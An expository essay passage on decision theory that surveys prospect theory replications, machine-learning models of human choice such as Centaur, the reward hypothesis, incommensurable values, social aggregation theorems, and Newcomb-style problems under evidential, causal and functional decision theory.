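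This difference can produce Allais's pattern. Cumulative prospect theory, the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, applies *w* to the chance of winning *at least* a given amount. Suppose nothing has a value of 0, $1 million a value of 1, and $5 million a value of 1.5. Gamble A is then worth 1. Gamble B offers a 10% chance of at least $5 million and a 99% chance of at least $1 million, so it is worth

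*w*(0.10) × 1.5 + [*w*(0.99) − *w*(0.10)] × 1 ≈ 0.92.

C is worth about 0.14 and D about 0.20. The theory therefore predicts A over B and D over C. Someone who maximised expected utility with the same three values would choose B and D.

Kahneman and Tversky's evidence came from 20 questions put to students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States. Between 64 and 141 people answered each question. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of these questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. When they pooled the countries, the results replicated for 94% of the questions and 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions that Kahneman and Tversky had used against expected utility theory. Within individual countries, 81% of the results replicated, but 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979, and the reflection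 effect was the weakest.

Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices in these comparisons, and expected utility theory for about 44%. Prospect theory had an advantage, because any choice that fits expected utility theory also fits some version of prospect theory, and because Kahneman and Tversky had selected the questions to show where expected utility theory fails. The results also describe majorities better than individuals. In an earlier replication that Ruggeri and colleagues discuss, no participant showed all nine of the paradoxes tested.

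### Completeness

Different people give different answers to the same question, so even the best theory will make errors unless it has information about each person. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore measure a theory's *completeness*, the share of the predictable variation that it captures:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

They applied this to data from 179 students in Zurich. For each of 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes, the students reported the smallest certain payment they would prefer to the lottery. The naive rule predicts that they will name the lottery's expected value. The researchers estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table, which predicts that each student will give the average of other students' answers to the same lottery. They fitted every theory to nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the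 rest.

| Prediction rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value (naive) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

For prospect theory, the calculation is (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23, or 95%. Its error was 67.38, compared with 103.81 for the naive rule, and hardly any of the remaining error could be removed without information about the individual students. Expected utility scored badly because the best-fitting utility function was almost a straight line, which made its predictions nearly the same as the naive rule's.

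A theory's completeness depends on which questions it is tested on. Fudenberg and colleagues warn that prospect theory might do worse on lotteries with more than two outcomes. They also tested a theory that people playing an unfamiliar game differ in how many steps ahead they reason about each other. It was 68% complete for one large set of games, but 97% complete for games in which one move was much better than the others against a random opponent. The best theory of the mistakes people make when they try to make up random sequences of coin tosses was only 24% complete. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several more settings in which economic models come close to 100%, including average rates of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

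A theory can also score well just because it is flexible. In the Zurich test, prospect theory has four adjustable parameters and expected utility has one. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) pairs completeness with a measure of *restrictiveness*, which is high if the theory fits made-up data badly. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) changes the completeness measure to penalize flexibility, by scoring a theory on the whole range of predictions it allows instead of only the best-fitting one.

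### Nearly ten thousand choice problems

A simple formula can account for people's choices when there are only fifty lotteries. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset.

They then trained neural networks to find the best version of each theory. The expected utility network could learn any utility curve, but it had to multiply each utility by the stated probability and add up the results. The prospect theory network could also learn its own weighting of probabilities. An unconstrained network received all the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles and could combine them in any way. The researchers tested the networks on new problems and counted how often each one identified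 the gamble that most people preferred.

| Model | What it can learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A utility curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | A utility curve and a probability weighting | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two of each, and when to use them | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Any function of the two gambles | 84.81% |

The network learned a utility curve much like those economists had proposed, but its curve predicted choices better than any of theirs. The researchers also tested 21 other well-known theories of risky choice, and none did better than prospect theory.

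The biggest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. Neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory allows this, since both value each gamble separately. Further tests showed that letting a payoff's value depend on the payoffs in the competing gamble helped considerably, while letting it depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble made little difference. This suggests that dropping the independence axiom is not enough. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) note in *Ever since Allais* that theorists who responded to Allais by relaxing it usually kept completeness and transitivity. But preferences may not be transitive if a gamble's value changes with the alternative.

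The mixture model captures most of this context effect by combining familiar utility and probability weighting functions, two of each. One utility function treats gains and losses alike, and the other is steeper for losses. One weighting function leaves probabilities roughly as they are, and the other exaggerates small ones. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how much the model uses each function. When one gamble is worse than the other in every outcome, the model instead predicts a fixed, learned probability that people will choose the better one.

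These gains are real but modest. Tossing a coin would be 50% accurate, and expected utility already achieves about 90% of the unconstrained network's improvement over that (31.41 / 34.81). This is compatible with its 11% in Zurich, because the score there depended on how far off each prediction was, and the baseline was expected value, which predicts choices much better than a coin toss.

The ranking also depends on the amount of data. With datasets of the size psychologists used to collect, theories designed by people tended to beat the networks. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data may have kept psychological theories simple.

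### Centaur

All these theories of risky choice leave out how people learn, plan and explore. To cover more of human behaviour, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur. They made it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

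The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted their choices better than specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average score is equivalent to giving a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also beat a specialised model when the researchers changed an experiment's story from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they gave it a task with three options after training it on a similar one with two. It did better than the original Llama on logical reasoning problems, which were absent from the training data.

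Critics doubt that Centaur gets these results by modelling how people think about the tasks. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of its advantage to patterns in people's successive choices, such as a tendency to repeat themselves. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur did best. They replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J. A model that obeyed would no longer have predicted what people did, but Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of past choices, Centaur still outperformed those models on two tasks. It did best with the original text, however, so it was using some information about the tasks.

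*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows why predicting the next choice can be a misleading test of a model. In one task, a player repeatedly chooses between two options that pay off 80% and 20% of the time. After 50 rounds the odds swap. People seldom switch options, so a rule that predicts "the same as last time" will be right on most rounds. But if the rule is used to play the game, it will probably stay with the wrong option long after the swap. When Centaur played with its own past choices as input, it adapted only weakly on average, and in some runs it never switched.

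In another task, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. But Namazova and colleagues looked at Centaur's choices round by round and found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more rounds left. A model can therefore match people's average performance without reproducing the behaviour the experiment was designed to study.

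Centaur also lacks human limits. Critics quoted in *Science* (2025) objected that it can recall more digits and react faster than people can. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that it could probably learn to fit almost any regular pattern, including memories that become easier to recall over time, which no serious theory of human memory allows. They see Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

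### Prediction without a compact theory

Centaur's results show that people's choices contain regularities that the specialised models miss. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), a successor that predicts what a person will do in one experiment from what they did in another, fits the data even better. But a short formula might still capture these regularities. Binz and colleagues found such a formula in one case where existing theories had fallen short.

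In that experiment, people chose between two products using positive or negative ratings from four experts who differed in reliability. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule predicted choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule didn't, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, which gave a readable formula that fitted as well as Centaur.

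Software can now do much of the work of finding compact theories. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a system that uses a language model to write cognitive theories as short computer programs. These programs matched or outperformed both Centaur and the best theories that people wrote. However, a formula that predicts how people choose between rated products doesn't explain how the same people learn which option is rewarding or when they stop exploring. Combining such formulas into one theory is a separate problem.

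## Can goals and values be reduced to one quantity?

Expected utility theory assigns each course of events a single number, which may depend on everything that happens in it. Reinforcement learning usually gets that number by adding up the rewards for each action, and the aim is to maximize the expected total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of all goals and purposes in this way.

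### When a sum of rewards is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories and of gambles over them. If the ranking obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history *h* has a utility *u*(*h*), and we can define the reward for each step as the change it makes in *u*. But calculating that reward may require remembering the entire history. Researchers usually want a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action.

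A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom. Take two possible futures and put the same experience *t* in front of both. This may weaken the agent's preference between them by some factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1, but the factor must be the same for every pair of futures. Bowling and colleagues proved that a ranking obeys all five axioms exactly when it follows the expected value of a utility function with

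*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*),

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for *t*. If γ is always 1, the utility of a history is simply the sum of its rewards.

A preference for variety violates the fifth axiom. Suppose a man wants curry on Tuesday if he had pizza on Monday, and pizza if he had curry. If he prefers one of the two dinners on its own, one of those Mondays reverses his preference. If he has no preference, either Monday creates one. Multiplying the strength of a preference by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot reverse it or create one where there was none.

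*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with the same structure, in which the task is to use each of two actions in exactly one of two states. We can picture a cleaning robot that alternates between a kitchen and a hall and has to sweep one and mop the other. Let *a* and *b* be the total rewards it would collect over time for sweeping and for mopping the kitchen, and *c* and *d* the totals for sweeping and for mopping the hall.

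| In the kitchen | In the hall | Does the task? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Mop | Yes | *a* + *d* |
| Mop | Sweep | Yes | *b* + *c* |
| Sweep | Sweep | No | *a* + *c* |
| Mop | Mop | No | *b* + *d* |

The two good policies together earn *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two bad ones, so no choice of rewards can make both good policies earn more than both bad ones. For example, if *a* and *d* are 1 and *b* and *c* are 0, the first good policy earns 2, but the second earns 0 and each bad policy earns 1.

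The problem disappears if the robot's state includes a record of what it did in the other room, because the designer can then reward the robot for doing something different. The same change fixes many other failures. But the more of the past a reward can depend on, the closer the reward hypothesis comes to restating von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a test for whether a Markov reward can express a task defined as a set of acceptable policies. Some reward makes exactly those policies optimal if and only if we can list the acceptable actions for each state separately, and a policy is acceptable whenever it sticks to the lists. "Always go in the same direction" and "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" both fail the test. In the second case, any reward that makes the mixture optimal also makes always playing rock optimal.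 Such failures are common even in tiny environments. When Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, there were nearly always some that no reward could express.

It is easy to find a reward function for a single policy that always takes the same action in the same state. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, we can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. Like a utility function that merely copies a policy, this reward adds no information beyond the policy itself.

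Objectives that limit an average can violate independence, one of the older axioms. Suppose a delivery firm wants the highest expected profit that keeps its expected emissions within 10 tonnes. Plan A earns 5 and emits 8 tonnes, while plan B earns 9 and emits 14. The firm prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the firm carries out its plan or leaves its vans in the depot, which earns nothing and emits 2 tonnes. Plan B's expected emissions fall to 8 tonnes, which is within the limit, and its expected profit is 4.5 against 2.5 for A. The firm now prefers B, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude from a similar example that such objectives don't always fit their definition of a goal. But the firm's aim is easy to understand, so one could equally conclude that the definition is too narrow.

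### Values that resist ranking

Writing down a reward function means accepting the completeness axiom, which says that any two outcomes can be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that this excludes goals with incomparable outcomes. A graduate who can't decide between law and music has no preference between them, but she might simply have failed to see which is better. Many philosophers think that in some cases there is no fact about which is better.

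The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Its main example comes from Joseph Raz, who compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good, because then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it isn't. This *small-improvement argument* applies the same test to value itself as the graduate's extra dollar example.

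Raz also thought that some relationships depend on a refusal to compare. A woman who is offered money to leave her husband for a month will probably be indignant. In Raz's view, this is because people who think companionship and money are commensurable are not capable of companionship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, since that would make it irrational for anybody to accept the offer. The philosopher Ruth Chang objects that, on Raz's account, incommensurability would depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

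The lack of a common unit is less serious than the lack of a ranking. Chang notes in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that giving a bonus to Oxfam may be morally better than buying a car, even if no unit measures the value of both. She thinks the lack of a unit still undermines expected utility theory. This seems too strong, because von Neumann and Morgenstern constructed a unit from preferences among gambles rather than assuming one.

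Chang accepts that Raz's two careers are neither equal nor ranked, but in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997) she denies that any two valuable things are incomparable. She believes in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls *parity*. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to have been more creative, and their fields are too different for them to have been exactly equal. But a series of sculptors could start with Michelangelo, with each slightly less creative than the one before, and end with somebody clearly less creative than Mozart, who is therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks that one such small step can't turn comparable things into incomparable ones, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. In *Heaps and Chains* (2014), Elson replies that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as one can "prove" that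 a single grain is a heap by removing grains from a heap one at a time.

Other philosophers keep the three usual relations and explain the hard cases differently. One explanation is that the legal career may be better, but we don't know enough to tell. Another is vagueness. Some men are borderline bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle whether they are bald. "Better" may have borderline cases too, so that it is indeterminate which career is better. This explanation assumes little, since everyone already accepts that language is vague. John Broome argued further that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but his argument depends on a principle to which critics have found many counterexamples.

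Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue that, of any two things we can assess for goodness, one is at least as good as the other. They think this is a matter of logic, just as it is a matter of logic that if John is "glofer" than Mary, and Mary is glofer than Fred, then John is glofer than Fred, whatever "glofer" means. Some of their arguments rely on the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to those arguments.

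All these accounts can explain why an extra dollar doesn't sway a graduate, but they differ on what should happen as she learns more. If her problem is ignorance, the pay rise needed to sway her should shrink towards zero. Parity and vagueness give no reason to expect this.

Even with parity, value could still be represented mathematically. Giving each career a range of scores does not work, because if the ranges for law and music overlap by more than a dollar's worth, the ranges for law and for law plus a dollar will overlap too. *Parity, interval value, and choice* contains a proof that ranges are incompatible with parity. A set of utility functions avoids this problem, because every function can rank law plus a dollar above law while some rank music above both and others rank it below both.

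### Combining several people's values

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, on certain assumptions, the only way to combine different people's utilities is to add them up. He assumed that each person's preferences among lotteries obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that society's preferences among the same lotteries do too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. Society's utility must then be

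*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*,

where *u*₁ is the first person's utility, *a*₁ is its weight, and so on. If society also prefers whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, we can take all the weights to be positive.

By the indifference assumption, society's utility depends only on the individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between two policies, each person's expected utility is the average of her utilities for the two, and the same holds for society. Society's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant, because no other function always preserves averages.

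The most disputed premise is that society's preferences should obey independence. In 1967 Peter Diamond challenged it with a case like this one. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, with equal claims. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben, so independence implies that a coin toss is no better than giving it to Ann. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a chance.

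Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't supply the weights. The unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so choosing the weights means deciding how a gain for Ann compares with a loss for Ben.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 seems to rule out what Harsanyi did. Arrow wanted a rule that turns any collection of individual rankings into a complete and transitive social ranking. He required that society prefer X to Y if everybody does, that its ranking of X and Y depend only on how people rank those two, and that no one person's preferences always prevail. With three or more options and at least two people, no rule meets all these conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles, as it did on the company board.

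The theorems don't conflict, because Arrow's rule must work for every possible collection of rankings, while Harsanyi considered one group with fixed preferences. Harsanyi's sum also uses the strength of preferences, which Arrow's condition on pairs of options rules out.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0 |

Y wins. Now suppose Ann comes to like Z better than Y, so that her scores for X, Y and Z are 1, 0 and 0.5. The totals for X and Y become 1.5 and 1, so X now beats Y, even though neither Ann nor Ben has changed their mind about which of those two is better. This violates Arrow's condition. Measuring how strongly people prefer each option isn't enough to avoid his result, because we still need a way to compare Ann's scale with Ben's.

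Incommensurable values make combining people's interests harder still. The philosopher Brian Hedden points out a problem with the natural principle that a plan is better overall if it is better for one person and not worse for anybody else. The principle leads to cycles if some options are on a par, as law and music might be if a small raise in one didn't make it the better career.

| Plan | Ann | Ben |
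|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law with a raise | Music |
| 2 | Law | Law with a raise |
| 3 | Music with a raise | Law |
| 4 | Music | Music with a raise |

Plan 1 is better than plan 2 for Ann and not worse for Ben, so it is better overall. By similar reasoning, plan 2 is better than plan 3, plan 3 than plan 4, and plan 4 than plan 1. The principle avoids this cycle only if it requires the better plan to be *at least as good* for everybody else, rather than merely not worse, and then it doesn't rank any of these four plans.

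### Value as a rate of progress

Two proposals from 2026 pull in opposite directions. Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce resource, such as money or computing time, into progress towards its goal. Suppose the agent spends *e*ᵢ on task *i*, and *k*ᵢ measures how much that task matters to the goal. Qian assumes that each extra unit spent on a task adds less than the last, that separate tasks contribute separately, and that a change of units (from pounds to pence, say) only adds a constant. It follows that

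*V* = Σ *k*ᵢ ln *e*ᵢ,

and that the agent should divide its budget in proportion to the weights *k*ᵢ.

Unlike bare utility theory, this formula rules out some behavior. It predicts that agents with fixed goals will divide a large budget in the same proportions as a small one. But richer families spend a smaller share of their income on food, as economists have known since the nineteenth century. We could let the weights change with income, but the formula would then predict much less. Qian accepts that the formula does not cover all-or-nothing goals, such as carrying enough water to cross a desert.

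The theory's other main result is about information. Suppose a gambler bets repeatedly on a fair coin, and a winning bet pays double the stake. Without a tip, his money can't grow in the long run. If he gets a tip that is right 90% of the time, he does best by putting 90% of his money on the tipped side and 10% on the other. His money then grows by a factor of about 1.8^0.9 × 0.2^0.1 ≈ 1.44 per toss. The natural logarithm of this factor, 0.37, equals the amount of information the tip carries about the coin. Qian acknowledges that this result generalises one John Kelly published in 1956, extending it from money to any resource that an agent can reinvest.

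Qian tested this on ten language models by calculating how fast a gambler's wealth would grow from betting on their answers to classification questions. On new questions, the growth rate rose almost one for one with the information in the answers. But both numbers were calculated from tallies of the models' right and wrong answers, so this is weak evidence that the theory describes what an agent values. In a later experiment, which was a better test, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 competed for a shared pool, and the better-informed ones grew faster by about the predicted amount. Another formula, for how far a population's goals would drift from their target, has not been properly tested because it requires agents whose goals stay different, and in all 72 runs the differences collapsed. Qian now claims only that this formula holds mathematically.

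Even if all these predictions had succeeded, they would not show that goals reduce to one quantity, because using the weights *k*ᵢ already assumes that the tasks trade off on a single scale.

### Many values without a common scale

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that living things measure all their goals and values on a single scale. Natural selection has given them many "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell for internal mechanisms that reject bad actions before they can kill the organism. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Pain, thirst, fear and curiosity work similarly in other circumstances. The crack of a twig can make fear take over from hunger, but in Heylighen's view the organism never combines all these signals into one total.

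*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) distinguishes a final goal that operates across generations from the many goals that serve it within a lifetime, such as finding food or regulating temperature. There could be a single measure of evolutionary success even if no animal has a single internal measure of value.

Heylighen also argues that maximising one utility function is physically impossible in a complex world. Even a game of chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. This is a good objection to exact maximisation, but not to having a single goal, since chess programs have one and play extremely well without examining every sequence. An agent may also have a utility function without calculating utilities, in the sense that we can describe even a thermostat with one. And a man who eats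 freely when hungry and later worries about his weight may still have a single utility function that depends on how hungry he is.

To show that the many values don't reduce to one, a biologist would have to find trade-offs that no single scale can fit. Suppose an animal in a given state of hunger will walk at most ten metres for a food pellet, and will put up with at most one degree of cold to save itself five metres. If it has one scale, and the distances and temperature changes are small enough for its exchange rates to stay constant, it should put up with about two degrees of cold for a pellet. If it instead has separate selectors that switch each other on and off, its exchange rates need not be consistent. In the human gambling data, the value people put on one gamble similarly depended on the other gamble on offer, but a single utility curve still predicted the majority's choices almost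 as well as the unconstrained network did.

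## Why is there no agreed rule for rational choice?

Even an agent that measures all its values on one scale has to judge how likely each outcome would be if it took a given action. This was easy in the gambling experiments, because the experimenters stated the odds and nobody's choice had any bearing on them. It is much harder when an action is evidence about something it can't influence.

### Newcomb's problem

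The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case in 1969. A woman faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. Yesterday a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, guessed what she would do. He put the million in box B if he expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if he expected her to take both. She cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

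If she takes only box B, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this, so she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, she can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. This seems a strong reason to take only box B.

But the predictor has already left, and nothing she does now will change what is in box B. If *p* is the probability that it holds the million, taking only box B is worth $1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000, whatever *p* is.

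The predictor doesn't have to be very good. If he is right with probability *q*, the first way of calculating makes the two options equal when

1,000,000*q* = 1,001,000(1 − *q*) + 1,000*q*,

which gives *q* = 0.5005. A friend who guesses right 51% of the time is therefore enough to create the conflict. Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, suggests that realistic versions might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas. A voter's decision to turn out, for example, may be evidence that people like her will turn out too, although it doesn't cause them to.

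### Three ways to imagine acting differently

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares proposed a new answer to such problems, which they compare with the two standard theories in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). All three maximise expected utility, but they use different probabilities because each has a different way of working out what would happen if the agent took a given action.

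- *Evidential decision theory* uses the ordinary conditional probability *P*(*o* | *a*), which is how likely outcome *o* is given the news that the agent has taken action *a*.
- *Causal decision theory* uses *P*(*o* | do(*a*)). The agent imagines changing her action and everything it causes, and holds everything else fixed.
- *Functional decision theory* uses *P*(*o* | do(*f*(*x*) = *a*)), where *f* is the agent's decision procedure and *x* is what she knows. She imagines that the procedure has a different output wherever anything computes it.

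The evidential theory recommends taking one box, and the causal theory recommends taking both. The functional theory also recommends taking one, but for a different reason. If two working calculators add 6,288 and 1,048, both will show 7,336, even if neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good predictor's prediction is linked to the woman's choice in the same way, because he has worked out what her procedure would do. When she imagines taking both boxes, she should therefore also imagine that he predicted it.

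Decision theories disagree about a case in which two identical twins must each choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her sister gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects, because defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. A functional decision theorist cooperates, because she reasons that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does.

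### The smoking lesion

Correlations that don't come from a prediction are a problem for evidential theory. In the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms described in 1980, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% for everyone else. A woman values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding death from cancer at $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem. She can expect $990,000 given that she abstains and $11,000 given that she smokes. So evidential theory seems to imply that she should abstain, even though abstaining wouldn't protect her. Causal and functional decision theory both imply that she should smoke.

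Ellery Eells defended the evidential theory by pointing out that the lesion works through a desire to smoke. A woman who notices this desire already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this defence and recommend that philosophers stop using the case. They add that if everyone followed evidential theory and abstained, smoking wouldn't be correlated with the lesion.

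They prefer a case in which knowing one's own desires doesn't help. A homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She then gets a letter from an honest and perfect predictor who knows whether the rumour is true. He explains that he sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 when she reads it, or she has termites and won't pay. Since she has received the letter, paying would prove that she has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays.

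Suppose the predictor considers 1,000 homeowners, of whom 100 have termites. If all of them would pay, he writes to the 900 without termites and collects $900,000. If all of them would refuse, he writes to the 100 with termites and collects nothing, but the number of infested houses is the same.

An evidential theorist might reply, correctly, that among the people who receive the letter, those who pay have sound houses and those who refuse don't, but the payments don't affect the condition of the houses. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that evidential theory is flawed but deny that Newcomb's problem shows it, since functional decision theory gives the same verdict there.

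### Death in Damascus

The best-known difficulty for causal theory comes from a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned into a decision problem in 1978. Death meets a man in Damascus and tells him, "I will come for you tomorrow." Death has already infallibly predicted which city the man will be in, and will go there. The man can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. He values his life at $1,000.

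If he is 90% sure that he will stay, then by causal reasoning staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899, so he should flee. But once he expects to flee, he also expects Death to be in Aleppo, and staying looks better. James Joyce, a defender of causal theory, thinks he should keep revising his beliefs until the two options look equally good, which happens when he is 50.05% sure that he will stay. He may then do either. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) objects that he will sometimes pay a dollar to flee and die in Aleppo, when he could have stayed and died without paying. A functional decision theorist stays, because she imagines Death's prediction changing along with her decision.

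Arif Ahmed made the problem worse by adding a merchant who sells a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict how it will land, so if the man tosses it to choose his city, he has an even chance of surviving. Otherwise he will certainly die. But causal theory treats Death's location as fixed. On that assumption, with travel to Aleppo now free, at least one of the two cities always offers an even chance or better, so going there is worth at least $500. Tossing the coin is worth only $499 after its $1 price, so if he follows causal theory, he turns it down.

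Joyce's method doesn't help with another case that Levinstein and Soares describe, in which the man can also climb Mount Olympus. The climb is expensive, but if he dies there he gets to talk to the gods, which he would greatly enjoy. The table gives the value of each result in dollars.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
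| Man in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Man on Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, each city is better for the man than Olympus, so no causal decision theorist will climb Olympus. But Death will be wherever the man is, so the only possible outcomes are those in which they meet, and the best of these is on Olympus.

Causal theorists can reply that Death has already committed to one place, and neither the coin nor the climb will move him. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz writes that most causal theorists don't think their theory gets such cases wrong. Their position is consistent, but it requires the man to refuse a coin he knows would give him an even chance of surviving, though he also knows he will die without it.

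Andy Egan's *psychopath button* raises a similar difficulty. A woman can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it, and she doesn't want to die. If she starts out thinking she is probably not a psychopath, pressing seems to be the right choice under causal theory, since it wouldn't turn her into one. Joyce's method does better here, because the closer she comes to pressing, the more she suspects that she is a psychopath, and the less she wants to press.

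### Accepting a known loss

Functional decision theory looks best in a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 when they get there. She can't enforce the deal, but she can spot a lie 99% of the time. Once the man is safe, he gains nothing by paying, so both causal and evidential decision theory tell him to keep his money. If he knows he won't pay, he can't honestly promise to, and the driver almost certainly leaves him to die. A man who follows functional decision theory would pay, so he can promise honestly and get the ride.

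An agent who follows functional decision theory will also accept losses that she can see coming. Suppose a blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, at a cost to her of $1,000,000, unless she sends $1,000. He runs the program only if he predicts that she will pay. If she is the kind who pays, she loses $1,000. If she is the kind who refuses, he misjudges her and runs the program 0.09% of the time, so she loses $900 on average. Under functional decision theory she should therefore refuse, even when he has misjudged her and refusing will certainly cost her $1,000,000. If his error rate were above 0.1%, she should pay under the same theory.

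Schwarz calls the advice to refuse blackmail insane. The victim is already being blackmailed, he argues, and can't choose not to be. But he concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He also thinks we can get the benefits of refusing without a new theory. A causal decision theorist who is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. Similarly, twins who care about each other will cooperate.

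The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) gives a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because he expected her to take the right one. If he had expected her to take the left box, he would have left it empty. He makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Under functional decision theory, she should take the left box, even though she knows exactly what will happen. MacAskill thinks a theory is unacceptable if it implies that people should choose the worse of two certain outcomes.

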